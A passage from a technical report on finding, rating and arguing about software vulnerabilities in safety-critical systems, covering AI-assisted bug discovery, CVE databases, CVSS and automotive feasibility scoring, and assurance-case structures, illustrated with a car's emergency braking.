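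The researchers also measured what the system missed, which few search reports do. It found 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities in the comparison, or 40%. If it found the same share of the unknown ones, it overlooked nearly a hundred in addition to the 66 it discovered. The real number may well be higher, since rules based on past discoveries are better at finding similar flaws. According to Help Net Security, the system was best at finding memory errors and weaker at finding flaws in logic and design. Inspecting compiled programs without source code cost about six times as much and produced more false alarms.

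The search found that a discontinued wireless access point had administrator credentials that its owner could not change. The manufacturer had already gone out of business, so the finding could not lead to a repair. A company that depends on such a component has to isolate or replace it.

### AI-based discovery in 2026

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best-documented case of AI-based search in a large program. Early experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false reports to be practical. The newer system tells a model that there is a bug in a particular file and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. Because the system runs the test, it can discard suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and engineers then remove duplicates, judge the results and write the fixes.

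Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla judged that normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger 180 of them, although an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over the browser. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla released 423 security fixes in total in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The logs contained many failed attempts at one type of attack, which an earlier design change had blocked. For a safety engineer, this is a good argument for design changes that remove a whole class of flaws.

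Mozilla's tools automatically identify memory errors in the browser, so the system can detect when a test has succeeded. A brake controller has no equivalent check, so a manufacturer searching for the stationary-object rule in the same way would have to supply a simulated road and a definition of failure.

The number of published flaws has risen steeply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes a measurable change in the pace of discovery to AI. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the group counted 5,045 CVE disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). By a different count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025.

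These totals do not measure how much worse software has become. Many of the flaws are old, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some organisations have been adding old records to the catalogue. Epoch AI (2026) points out that more people may also be looking for flaws. The totals also undercount some flaws. Mozilla put 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE identifiers, and cloud providers often repair flaws in their own services without requesting an identifier.

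Attackers have used only a small share of the new flaws. Google's group found that 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) gives VulnCheck's figure as about 1.4%, based on VulnCheck's own catalogue of exploited flaws. The sources also differ on whether exploitation is rising. Google's group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, whereas Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in the US government's catalogue by late July. All these figures may grow because, as The Next Web cautions, evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure.

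A manufacturer should not take 0.23% as the probability that somebody will attack a given flaw in its product. The figure is an average over all kinds of software, most of it unlike a brake controller. It also does not apply to flaws that cause harm without an attacker.

In a recent industrial example, the security company Claroty found 23 vulnerabilities in Copeland's XWEB Pro, a controller for refrigeration in supermarkets, warehouses and healthcare facilities. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the related XWEB EVO, one of which gives an attacker full control with a single request and no password. VulnCheck had set up decoy devices to observe attacks, and Clubic reports that the first attempt came 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. Copeland had stopped issuing fixes for these controllers in March. French investigators also found XWEB controllers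 among the equipment that saboteurs had compromised in an attack on refrigeration at some 700 supermarkets, although VulnCheck sees no connection between that campaign and the attempts on its decoys.

### Searching the public databases

Once the manufacturer has its inventory, it can check each component for published flaws. Most companies do this automatically with the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. A CVE record normally arrives there within an hour of publication. NIST's analysts then add details, which they call enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that these details include the type of weakness and a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions, which other companies' tools can match against an inventory.

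Analysts fell behind in enriching entries in the National Vulnerability Database in February 2024, when their contract lapsed. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 entries were waiting to be enriched, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), which summarises a report by a US government inspector. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster.

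On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. It still lists all entries but prioritises three groups: flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had already given one. Users can request analysis of a particular entry by email.

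"Critical" in this order does not mean critical to safety. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists operating systems, web browsers and network management tools among the critical product types. The operating system in the illustrative car may qualify, but a specialised library for decoding camera images may not. A flaw in that library would still have an entry but might lack a product statement from NIST, so an automatic search could miss it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not catch every flaw with a high potential impact. Manufacturers therefore also need to read the original CVE records and their suppliers' notices.

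### The claim of "no known vulnerabilities"

A supplier can truthfully report no known vulnerabilities after searching very little. A vulnerability may also be known to some parties and not to others. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports a flaw that exposed sensitive data in a product used worldwide, but Google did not name the vendor, so a hospital could not tell from the announcement whether it had the product. Forescout has likewise withheld the names of three network stacks while their developers investigate. This confidentiality gives developers time to prepare a repair, but in the meantime customers will not find the flaw by searching a vulnerability database.

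The claim also goes out of date faster than it used to. By August 2026, an assessor who had accepted a database search from January would be relying on a result that predated tens of thousands of new entries. A search with AI models can cost a few thousand dollars, and an attacker may run one, so an assessor can reasonably ask why a supplier has not tried it.

A supplier's claim about vulnerabilities is more useful if it gives the component versions, the date, the databases and search methods used, and the flaws that each method found. It should also include some measure of what the search misses. The supplier can get one by running its tools on an old version of the component with known flaws, or on a copy in which a colleague has planted flaws, and counting how many the tools find. "We found nothing, with a method that finds 40% of known flaws" is a much weaker statement than "no known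 vulnerabilities", but it is more useful to an assessor.

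## Rating how serious a vulnerability is

A thorough search usually turns up more flaws than a car manufacturer can correct before its next release. The manufacturer has to decide which to correct first and whether the car can go on sale with the rest, so it needs to measure how serious each flaw is. Safety and security engineers measure different things, and they can rank the same two flaws in opposite orders.

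### Frequency and severity

Safety engineers rate a hazard by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes how engineers estimate this risk for each hazard, decide how far they must reduce it, and derive target failure rates for the system's parts. For cars, ISO 26262 also takes into account how often a car is in a situation where the hazard matters and how easily the driver can prevent the harm.

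Suppose each of a million cars needs its emergency braking for a pedestrian once every 50 years. That makes 20,000 demands a year, where a demand is an occasion on which the protection has to act. If the system fails on one demand in 1,000, it will fail to brake for about 20 pedestrians a year.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, groups the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate limits for functions that work continuously and functions that act only on demand:

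| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous functions | Failures per demand, on-demand functions |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

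Engineers can use records of wear and breakage to estimate how often hardware fails. For software, Habli and colleagues say that testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate no lower than one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 114,155 years of testing. Standards therefore call for more rigorous development methods at higher integrity levels, but Habli and colleagues object that a good process does not necessarily produce the required failure rate. An assessor therefore cannot infer how often a program fails from the label "SIL 3 software", which indicates only how rigorously it was supposed to be developed.

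### Testing for a failure probability

Testing can provide a figure for the failure probability if the target is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for which the target was one failure in 1,000 demands. If a system had exactly that failure probability, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls below 1% at 4,603 tests. A less reliable system would be even less likely to pass them all, so engineers who see 4,603 passes in a row can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

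The calculation is valid only if the testers draw the demands at random from the operational profile, the demands are independent of each other, and the testers notice every failure. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. The reactor's operator had a simulator that could produce representative demands. Testers of the car would have to reproduce the mix of streets, speeds, weather and pedestrians that a million cars will meet, which is much harder.

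If the system fails during the test, its developers correct the fault and start again. Even a poor system will eventually pass if the same test is repeated enough times, so Littlewood and Wright calculate a new length that takes the failure into account. The corrected system needs 5,635 further successes after a failure on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 after a failure on the 4,602nd, because the longer run of earlier successes also counts as evidence of reliability.

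*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how the bound changes if the assumed operational profile is wrong. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Only six of the tests cover one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of the rare class lowers the bound to about 2 in 1,000, so testers can guard against moderate errors in the profile with relatively few extra tests.

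### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker can change the profile completely. If an attacker sends the system in that example only demands from the rare class, the other 2,994 tests are irrelevant, and by the same method the remaining six support only the claim that the failure probability is at most 39%. Even this figure assumes that the attacker chooses at random within the class. An attacker who knows one failing input can make the system fail every time by repeating it.

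More random testing hardly helps. Suppose the brake controller fails only when a four-byte field in a message has one rare value, a kind of fault that random fuzzing also tends to miss. Then 4,603 random tests will almost certainly not reveal the fault, and the claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 will be true. But an intruder who has found the value and can send messages to the car can still trigger the failure.

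Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tentatively proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before succeeding, much as engineers measure reliability by the time until a failure. Effort includes money, time and skill, as well as work that never touches the target, such as practising on another copy of the system or bribing an employee. To turn effort into a frequency of successful attacks, analysts would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend over the years, which Littlewood and colleagues considered hard to find out and very dependent on the setting.

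Analysts can still say that one attack is more likely than another. In *Notions of Risk* (2016), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Martyn Thomas argues that relative likelihoods make sense even though exploitation is not a random process. For example, a mass escape from the prison next door makes a burglary more likely. However, these likelihoods change when the defender acts. If the car's manufacturer blocks the easiest attack, the second easiest becomes more likely. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, the risk analyst Parnell warns that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards may underestimate the risk, because adversaries observe weaknesses and adapt their plans.

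### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Most published vulnerabilities come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams. The base score is meant to describe a flaw in general, assuming a reasonable worst case. Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, calculates it from two parts:

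- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10. If the impact score is zero, the base score is also zero. A somewhat different formula applies when the flaw lets an attacker affect components under separate security control.

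The analyst chooses a value for each metric from a short list, and each value has a fixed number:

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker has to be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (rated separately) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

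Suppose an intruder within radio range of the illustrative car can, with difficulty, alter one number in the brake controller, so that braking starts 0.3 seconds later than it should. At 50 km/h the car travels about four metres in that time, which can be enough to kill a pedestrian. A second flaw lets anyone on the internet copy all the customer data from the manufacturer's smartphone service. The calculation is as follows:

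| | Altered braking threshold | Leak of customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 |
| Impact | Low integrity: 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 | High confidentiality: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 |
| Base score | 3.03, rounded up to 3.1 | 7.48, rounded up to 7.5 |
| Severity band | Low (0.1 to 3.9) | High (7.0 to 8.9) |

An analyst could object that the braking attack deserves a high integrity rating because even a small malicious change has a serious consequence. FIRST's definition allows this if the consequence is serious for the affected component, but here the controller keeps working and the serious consequence is for the pedestrian. Even with a high rating, the score is 5.3, well below the leak's. The manufacturer can also declare that integrity is especially important in its product, which raises the two possible scores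 to 3.8 and 7.1, both still lower than the leak's.

FIRST explicitly places threats to life and property outside the scope of CVSS and expects users to consider them separately. Fixing a car's flaws in order of base score would therefore be a mistake.

### Harm to people in CVSS version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the formula with a ranking by experts. The developers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare examples from the sets. They used the answers to rank the sets and build a table of scores. A small adjustment then separates combinations within a set.

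The metrics also changed, so analysts now rate effects on the vulnerable system separately from effects on other systems. They distinguish defences that the attacker has to defeat from other conditions that the attack depends on, such as the timing of two events.

Version 4.0 records harm to people in two places. A supplier can add an optional safety flag to indicate that the flaw could cause at least a major injury. The flag never changes the score, and FIRST warns that its absence does not mean the flaw is harmless. The organisation that uses the product can set a separate safety value, which does affect the score. If the supplier recorded no effect on other systems, this value moves the flaw from the least to the most severe of the three levels for such effects.

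This division exists because a supplier of, say, an operating system may not know whether its customer will put it in a car or a ticket machine. As a result, a published base score can never include the safety value. When other information is missing, version 4.0 uses the worst case, so a flaw is treated as already under attack until somebody enters a better value, but it has no such default for safety. If a car manufacturer copies its suppliers' scores into a list, those scores will therefore not reflect safety, even if every supplier has set the flag.

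CVSS also assigns the same safety value whether a vulnerability could cause a major injury (such as a broken leg), one death or several deaths. The definitions come from IEC 61508, which has a separate category for each.

### Rating the effort of an attack

Under the car industry's standard, ISO/SAE 21434, analysts instead rate how feasible each attack path is. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), feasibility ranges from high for a path that takes little effort to very low for one that takes very high effort. One permitted rating method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. The analyst rates five factors and then, according to the software maker No Magic's manual for its modelling tool, adds up the points.

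The table gives the points the car standard suggests, with a possible rating of the braking attack. The rating assumes that a skilled attacker needs between one and six months, some restricted technical documents and a programmable radio, and must stay close to the car.

| Factor | Points | Braking attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 |
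| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built 9 | 4 |
| Total | | 34 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The braking attack has very low feasibility. The analyst then combines this result with a separate damage rating which, under the standard, covers safety, finances, operation and privacy. The possible death of a pedestrian therefore gets its own rating, unlike in the CVSS base score.

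The standard also allows analysts to derive feasibility from the exploitability part of CVSS or from where the attacker has to be. With the suggested conversions, the braking attack's feasibility is low based on its exploitability of 1.62, but medium based on its origin in an adjacent network. The same attack can therefore receive three different ratings under one standard, so a reader of a risk analysis needs to know which method the analysts used.

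Another weakness is that the points depend heavily on a few boundaries. An attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more for elapsed time than one that takes four, which can change its feasibility rating from high to low. Few analysts can predict an attacker's working time that precisely.

### Medical devices and decision trees

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote a rubric for applying CVSS version 3 to medical devices. The analyst determines each metric's value by answering a series of questions in clinical terms, for example whether an attacker could change the data that a device uses to deliver treatment. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the rubric as a tool that manufacturers can use when reporting to the agency. The questions help hospitals and suppliers interpret phrases such as "serious consequence" in the same way. But the rubric keeps the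 CVSS formula, so difficulty still lowers the score of an attack on an infusion pump, even if the attack could kill a patient.

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does without a score. An organisation that uses a vulnerable product works through a decision tree with questions such as these:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has someone published a working example?
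2. How exposed is the system to attackers?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. How badly could it harm people or the organisation's essential work?

Each path through the tree ends in an action: do nothing for now, correct the flaw at the next scheduled maintenance, correct it sooner, or correct it immediately. The organisation can alter the tree to fit its own policy. A car manufacturer could decide never to choose "do nothing for now" for a flaw that might kill someone. If the rating were instead a sum of points, a flaw that was hard enough to exploit could be rated low even though it might kill someone.

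Rating harm requires judgement. Under CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, harm falls into the lowest level if it meets any one of several conditions, including minor injuries at worst or a small reduction in the system's safety margins. A delay of 0.3 seconds could count as a small reduction in the margin, but it can also cause a death. An analyst should classify the attack by its worst realistic outcome.

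### How far raters agree

NIST's analysts have compared their own CVSS ratings with those of the organisations that reported the flaws. One of these comparisons, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023), includes CVE-2019-9493, a flaw in a smartphone app for unlocking and starting cars. CERT/CC and NIST chose the same value for five of the eight metrics. CERT/CC thought an attack needed a user to do something and affected only integrity, while NIST thought it needed no user action and affected confidentiality and availability as well. CERT/CC's values give a score of 6.5, and NIST's give 9.8.

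Agreeing on most metrics does not guarantee similar scores. For CVE-2021-26725, NIST agreed with the reporting organisation on six of the eight metrics, but the two differences lower the score from 7.2 to 4.9. The two sides agreed on all eight metrics for CVE-2021-26726, but on only three for CVE-2024-45335, where they differed on whether the attacker has to be on a nearby network or on the computer itself. NIST chose the computer because the vulnerable program reads a file stored there.

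These comparisons are individual cases, so they do not show how often raters disagree. They are also not controlled tests, because the two sides may have had different information. NIST noted that it identified no effects on integrity or availability for CVE-2021-26725, but this may only mean that the public description mentioned none. A manufacturer that reads the same description will have the same difficulty judging those effects.

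The formula introduces much less error than the choice of values. NIST (2022) examined it because critics had found some of its features unintuitive and unexplained. The draft of this study, *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, compared CVSS scores with those from the closest scoring systems that fully match the recorded opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, whereas the choice of values made a difference of 3.3 points for the smartphone app. The study measured only how faithfully the formula reproduces the experts' opinions, not whether high-scoring flaws do more damage.

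An assessor should therefore ask for the individual values as well as the score. FIRST already requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the values too. The manufacturer can also have two people separately rate a sample of flaws, which is an easy way to find out how much its ratings depend on who makes them.

### Choosing a rating

CVSS is a reasonable starting point for deciding which published flaws to fix first on an ordinary office computer, provided the user adds information about actual attacks. Attackers exploit only a small share of new flaws, so a security team that relied on the base score alone would spend time on many that nobody exploits. A decision tree suits the same task if the organisation has to act quickly and wants to settle its policy in advance.

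Effort ratings are most useful during design, when the manufacturer can still change the car, because they show how much harder a protection would make an attack. For example, if the controller accepts a new threshold only through a cable inside the car, the window of opportunity changes from moderate to difficult and the effort rating rises by six points. The base score is less helpful here because it has only two levels of attack complexity.

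To decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, the manufacturer has to start from the hazard. It should record how badly people could be hurt, then rate the likelihood by frequency for accidents and ordinary use, and by the attacker's effort for attacks. Both methods are necessary because some flaws, such as the rule that deletes stationary objects, can cause harm without an attacker. CVSS does not apply to that rule and there is no effort to rate, yet it may be the deadliest flaw in the car. Its seriousness depends on how often a pedestrian stops in front of a moving car, which road-traffic data can help to estimate.

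When an attack and an accident can cause the same hazard, adding their likelihoods makes little sense because the ratings have no common unit. The accident might be rated "once in 100,000 demands" and the attack "very low feasibility". It is safer to keep the two ratings separate and require each to be acceptable on its own.

### Effort ratings and cheap AI work

Effort ratings are based on the assumption that time and skill are scarce, but AI models are reducing the need for both. Forescout's AI-based search took about 90 hours, while comparable manual work had taken nine months. In the table of points, nine months counts for 19 points and 90 hours for 1 or 4. The comparison is rough, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but it shows that time, the factor with the most points, can lose most of them within a few years.

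The braking attack had 34 points. If AI models reduce the time needed to less than a month, the total falls to 21 and the feasibility rises from very low to low. If they reduce the time to a week and also allow a proficient attacker to do an expert's work, the total falls to 15 and the feasibility is medium. Once someone publishes a ready-made tool, a layman can repeat the attack on the unchanged car in an afternoon without any restricted documents, so the total falls to 8 and the feasibility is high.

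Models do less to reduce the other two factors, because the attacker still has to be near the car and have a suitable radio. They partly reduce the difficulty of obtaining knowledge of the product. A model can work out much of what a confidential design document contains by analysing the compiled program, but it cannot deduce a secret key from a well-designed system. A manufacturer that wants its ratings to last should therefore prefer protections that depend on physical access or keys over those that depend on the attacker's lack of time or skill.

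The CVSS base score hardly changes in these circumstances, because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the system and the flaw well. The score is therefore more stable than an effort rating, but it does not show when an attack becomes easy. Only the separate threat rating changes, after someone has published an example attack or started attacking.

An effort rating should state its date and the tools it assumes the attacker has. The analyst can also recalculate the total with no points for time and expertise. For the braking attack this gives 11, which is high feasibility, so the original rating depended entirely on the attacker being slow or unskilled. That is a weak reason to leave the flaw uncorrected if it could cause a death.

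## Setting out vulnerabilities in an assurance case

Once a manufacturer has found and rated the flaws in its emergency braking, it has to explain to an assessor why the car is safe enough with those that remain. The assurance case should give the reasons to believe that the list of flaws is complete and that the remaining flaws are harmless, because the rated list does not include those reasons.

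### Three routes to a safety justification

Bishop and colleagues describe three ways to justify that a system is safe. The manufacturer can support claims about how the system behaves, show that it complied with accepted standards, or show that potential vulnerabilities do no harm. For the illustrative car, a claim about behaviour could be that full braking starts within 0.2 seconds. Evidence of compliance could be an audit against ISO 26262. To address vulnerabilities, the manufacturer would show that it has corrected each flaw, such as the missing length check in the update program, or that the flaw cannot affect the brakes.

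Compliance works well where technology changes slowly and a standard reflects long experience. Claims about behaviour have an advantage where technology changes fast, because a manufacturer can meet the same goal by a new method. Manufacturers can also combine the routes, which is especially useful for a system with bought-in parts. The car's manufacturer can say a lot about the behaviour of its own brake controller. It may know little about how a supplier developed the operating system, so for that part it will rely more on showing that known flaws cannot affect the brakes.

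An argument about behaviour usually works from the top down, splitting the claim that the car is safe into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. An argument about vulnerabilities works from the bottom up. It starts with a weakness in one part and traces its possible effects on that part and then on the car. This brings in flaws such as the missing length check, which nobody is likely to find by splitting up the claim "the car brakes in time". *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (Hong Fong and Wheeler, 2018) describes safety and security as negative properties, meaning that the system never does certain things. A test in one situation is therefore weak evidence, since the system may still do the forbidden thing in another.

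HARMONICS, a European research project on software in nuclear plants, set out to combine the three routes, with claims about behaviour in the lead. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, illustrate the plan with a computer system S that has to guarantee a condition C in the plant. The top claim splits into two: the specification of S is adequate to guarantee C, and the software implements the specification correctly. The argument for the specification then draws on all three routes:

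- Standards: the engineers followed a recognised process for writing and checking specifications. This evidence would typically not mention C at all.
- Behaviour: an analysis that combines a model of the plant with a model of the specification shows that C always holds.
- Vulnerabilities: a search for unsafe behaviour that the specification would cause, whether by action or by inaction, leaves only acceptable risks.

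Suppose the rule that deletes stationary objects is in the car's specification as well as its code. An audit of the process could find nothing wrong, and a proof that the code follows the specification would succeed. To find the problem, the engineers would have to simulate a road on which a pedestrian stops, or search for ways the specification could lead to someone being hurt. The HARMONICS researchers report that defects in specifications are a significant cause of failure even in highly reliable systems.

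Evidence of a sound process still gives an assessor reason to trust the other evidence, for instance to believe that testers ran their tests on the right version of the software. The example is simplified and comes from a framework that was still under development, so it illustrates how to combine the routes but does not show that combining them leads to better decisions.

### A device case before and after attackers

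In their 2013 paper on security and safety, Bloomfield and colleagues work out what happens to an existing safety case when its authors start to consider attackers. Their example is the skeleton of a case for a device such as an infusion pump. Each claim has a number:

1. The top claim, C0, is that the device in use delivers its service acceptably, which includes being safe. It splits into a claim that the device is acceptable now (C11) and a claim that it will stay so (C12).
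2. The claim about the present depends on the device's configuration (C21), the users' training (C22) and the condition of the device as purchased (C31).
3. Nobody evaluates every single pump. The claim about the purchased device therefore depends on the evaluation of an example (C41) and on the supply chain delivering an equivalent device (C42).
4. The claim about the evaluated example depends on its safety properties (C51), on the treatment of vulnerabilities and hazards (C52) and on a suitable design (C53).
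5. The claim about the future depends on somebody or something detecting events such as component failures and responding to them (C23).

The table shows how attackers affect the main claims.

| Claim | Effect of considering attackers |
|---|---|
| C0: acceptable service | Changes. The case has to describe the attackers it assumes. It also needs claims that the device keeps information confidential and does not help anyone attack it or other systems. |
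| C12: acceptable in future | Changes. Future events now include malicious ones, and protections that weaken as attackers improve. |
| C21 and C22: configuration and training | The wording stays, but the claims need more detail, such as independent checks of settings and training in security. |
| C42: equivalent device delivered | The wording stays, but the claim becomes particularly important. |
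| C51 and C53: safety properties and design | Both become wider, because the device now has security functions that may conflict with its safety functions. |
| C52: vulnerabilities and hazards | Changes. The claim has to cover flaws that enter at any stage of the device's life and through any organisation involved, as well as flaws in the product itself. |

The supply-chain claim, C42, can keep the same wording but needs different evidence once attackers are considered. A delivered device may differ from the evaluated one by accident, through a manufacturing fault or a small software change that nobody thought important, but an attacker may also have replaced the software on purpose. In the illustrative car, C42 has to hold again after every wireless update, because updates can change the car's software. The manufacturer could support the claim with tests showing that the car refuses unsigned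 software, and with records of who can use the signing key.

The change to C52 affects the evidence. Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in software tools, because a faulty compiler can produce a faulty program. Bloomfield and colleagues add that an attacker could alter a tool to insert code or to omit some of its findings. A clean report from a static analysis tool therefore can't be trusted more than the computer on which the tool ran.

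C12 is difficult because attackers improve. An engineer can roughly predict how a brake disc will wear over ten years, but has no comparable way to predict what attackers will be able to do by then. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that this may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in service. They also expect it will be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety risks.

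Some claims are linked to entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls. The configuration claim, for example, corresponds to controls such as giving each user as few permissions as possible. These links make it easier to collect evidence of compliance, but an assessor still has to find out whether each control works in this device.

### Building the case from defects, assets or an existing argument

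*Arguing Security* (Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock, 2007), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, splits the claim that a system is acceptably secure into claims about the stages at which flaws arise: requirements, design, coding and operation. It then divides the coding claim into one for each type of defect. It supports the claim that a program has no buffer overflows with four kinds of evidence: the programmers' training, a review by experienced colleagues, a static analysis in which every warning turned out to be a false alarm, and tests with invalid inputs. This argument also serves as a template for other types of coding defect. Each type needs at least one of review, static analysis and testing, and the template's user can require two or all three where a defect could do serious damage.

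This structure would suit the missing length check well, and a reader can see at once which method covers which type of defect. It helps much less with flaws that do not belong to a known type, such as the rule that deletes stationary objects.

CASCADE, a security method designed for the car industry, starts from the assets worth protecting, which can include ones that safety depends on. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) traces the method to ISO/SAE 21434. For the example car, one asset is the brake software, and the security goal is that only the manufacturer can change it. The next part of the case covers threats to this goal, such as an intruder who installs altered software by sending an overlong message. The following part gives the manufacturer's response to each threat, which here is to reduce the risk by requiring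 the update program to reject overlong messages. Test results supply the evidence. A separate part holds claims that apply to all the company's products, such as those about staff training.

Fransson, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of Security Assurance Cases in Agile Medical Device Development*, tried CASCADE on an app that a large pharmaceutical company uses to collect data in clinical studies. They built part of a security assurance case and found 17 possible uses for such cases, including planning tests and demonstrating compliance. Six employees took part, and one contributed 15 of the uses. The study suggests the method can fit into a company's way of working, but did not test whether the case improved decisions.

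Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada built an assurance case for wireless car updates that treated safety and security as equals. It helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates, but they later came to doubt the approach of treating the two equally. Their paper *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* instead starts with a finished safety case, goes through it claim by claim and marks each place where malicious intent would invalidate it.

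Bandur and colleagues use the example of a disposable coffee cup. The safety case includes claims that the seller stores the cups away from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, puts storage instructions on the packages, and checks the storage weekly. None of this would stop somebody from poisoning the cups. The simplest repair is to add claims that the seller restricts access to the store, vets the people who enter and protects the packages from tampering. But the case would then have separate safety and security branches that partly repeat each other, and conflicts between them would be easy to overlook. Bandur and colleagues therefore merge the claims, so that at least two people check the packages each week for both damage and tampering, and nobody can alter the record of the check afterwards.

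The starting point affects which flaws a case is likely to cover, as two flaws in the illustrative car show:

| Structure | Missing length check | Rule that deletes stationary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Device case | Under vulnerabilities and hazards (C52) | Under safety properties (C51) or hazards (C52) |
| Software Engineering Institute | Under coding defects | Probably absent, because the top claim is about security |
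| CASCADE | As a way to attack the brake software | Absent unless an attacker could make use of it |
| McMaster | Where malicious intent invalidates a claim about updates | In the original safety case, if its authors found the hazard |

For a claim about the safety of the whole car, the device case or the McMaster method is the better starting point. Bandur and colleagues say their method is not a full security analysis, so it might not cover the theft of customer data, for instance. A manufacturer can use one of the security structures for the branch about attacks, as long as another branch covers accidents and ordinary use.

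### The claim that nothing important is missing

Every structure above contains a list of defects, assets, threats or hazards. An argument that deals with each item on a list supports its conclusion only if the list contains everything important. No test can show this directly, because people cannot test an item they have not thought of.

According to *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), CASCADE requires at least one claim about completeness wherever the argument splits and at least one about evidence quality wherever evidence appears. The requirement makes these claims explicit but does not show that they are true. Bandur and colleagues propose a general way to support such claims. To support the claim that a team has identified all hazards, the case first states that experts used a state-of-the-art method, then that an independent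 team looked for more hazards and found none.

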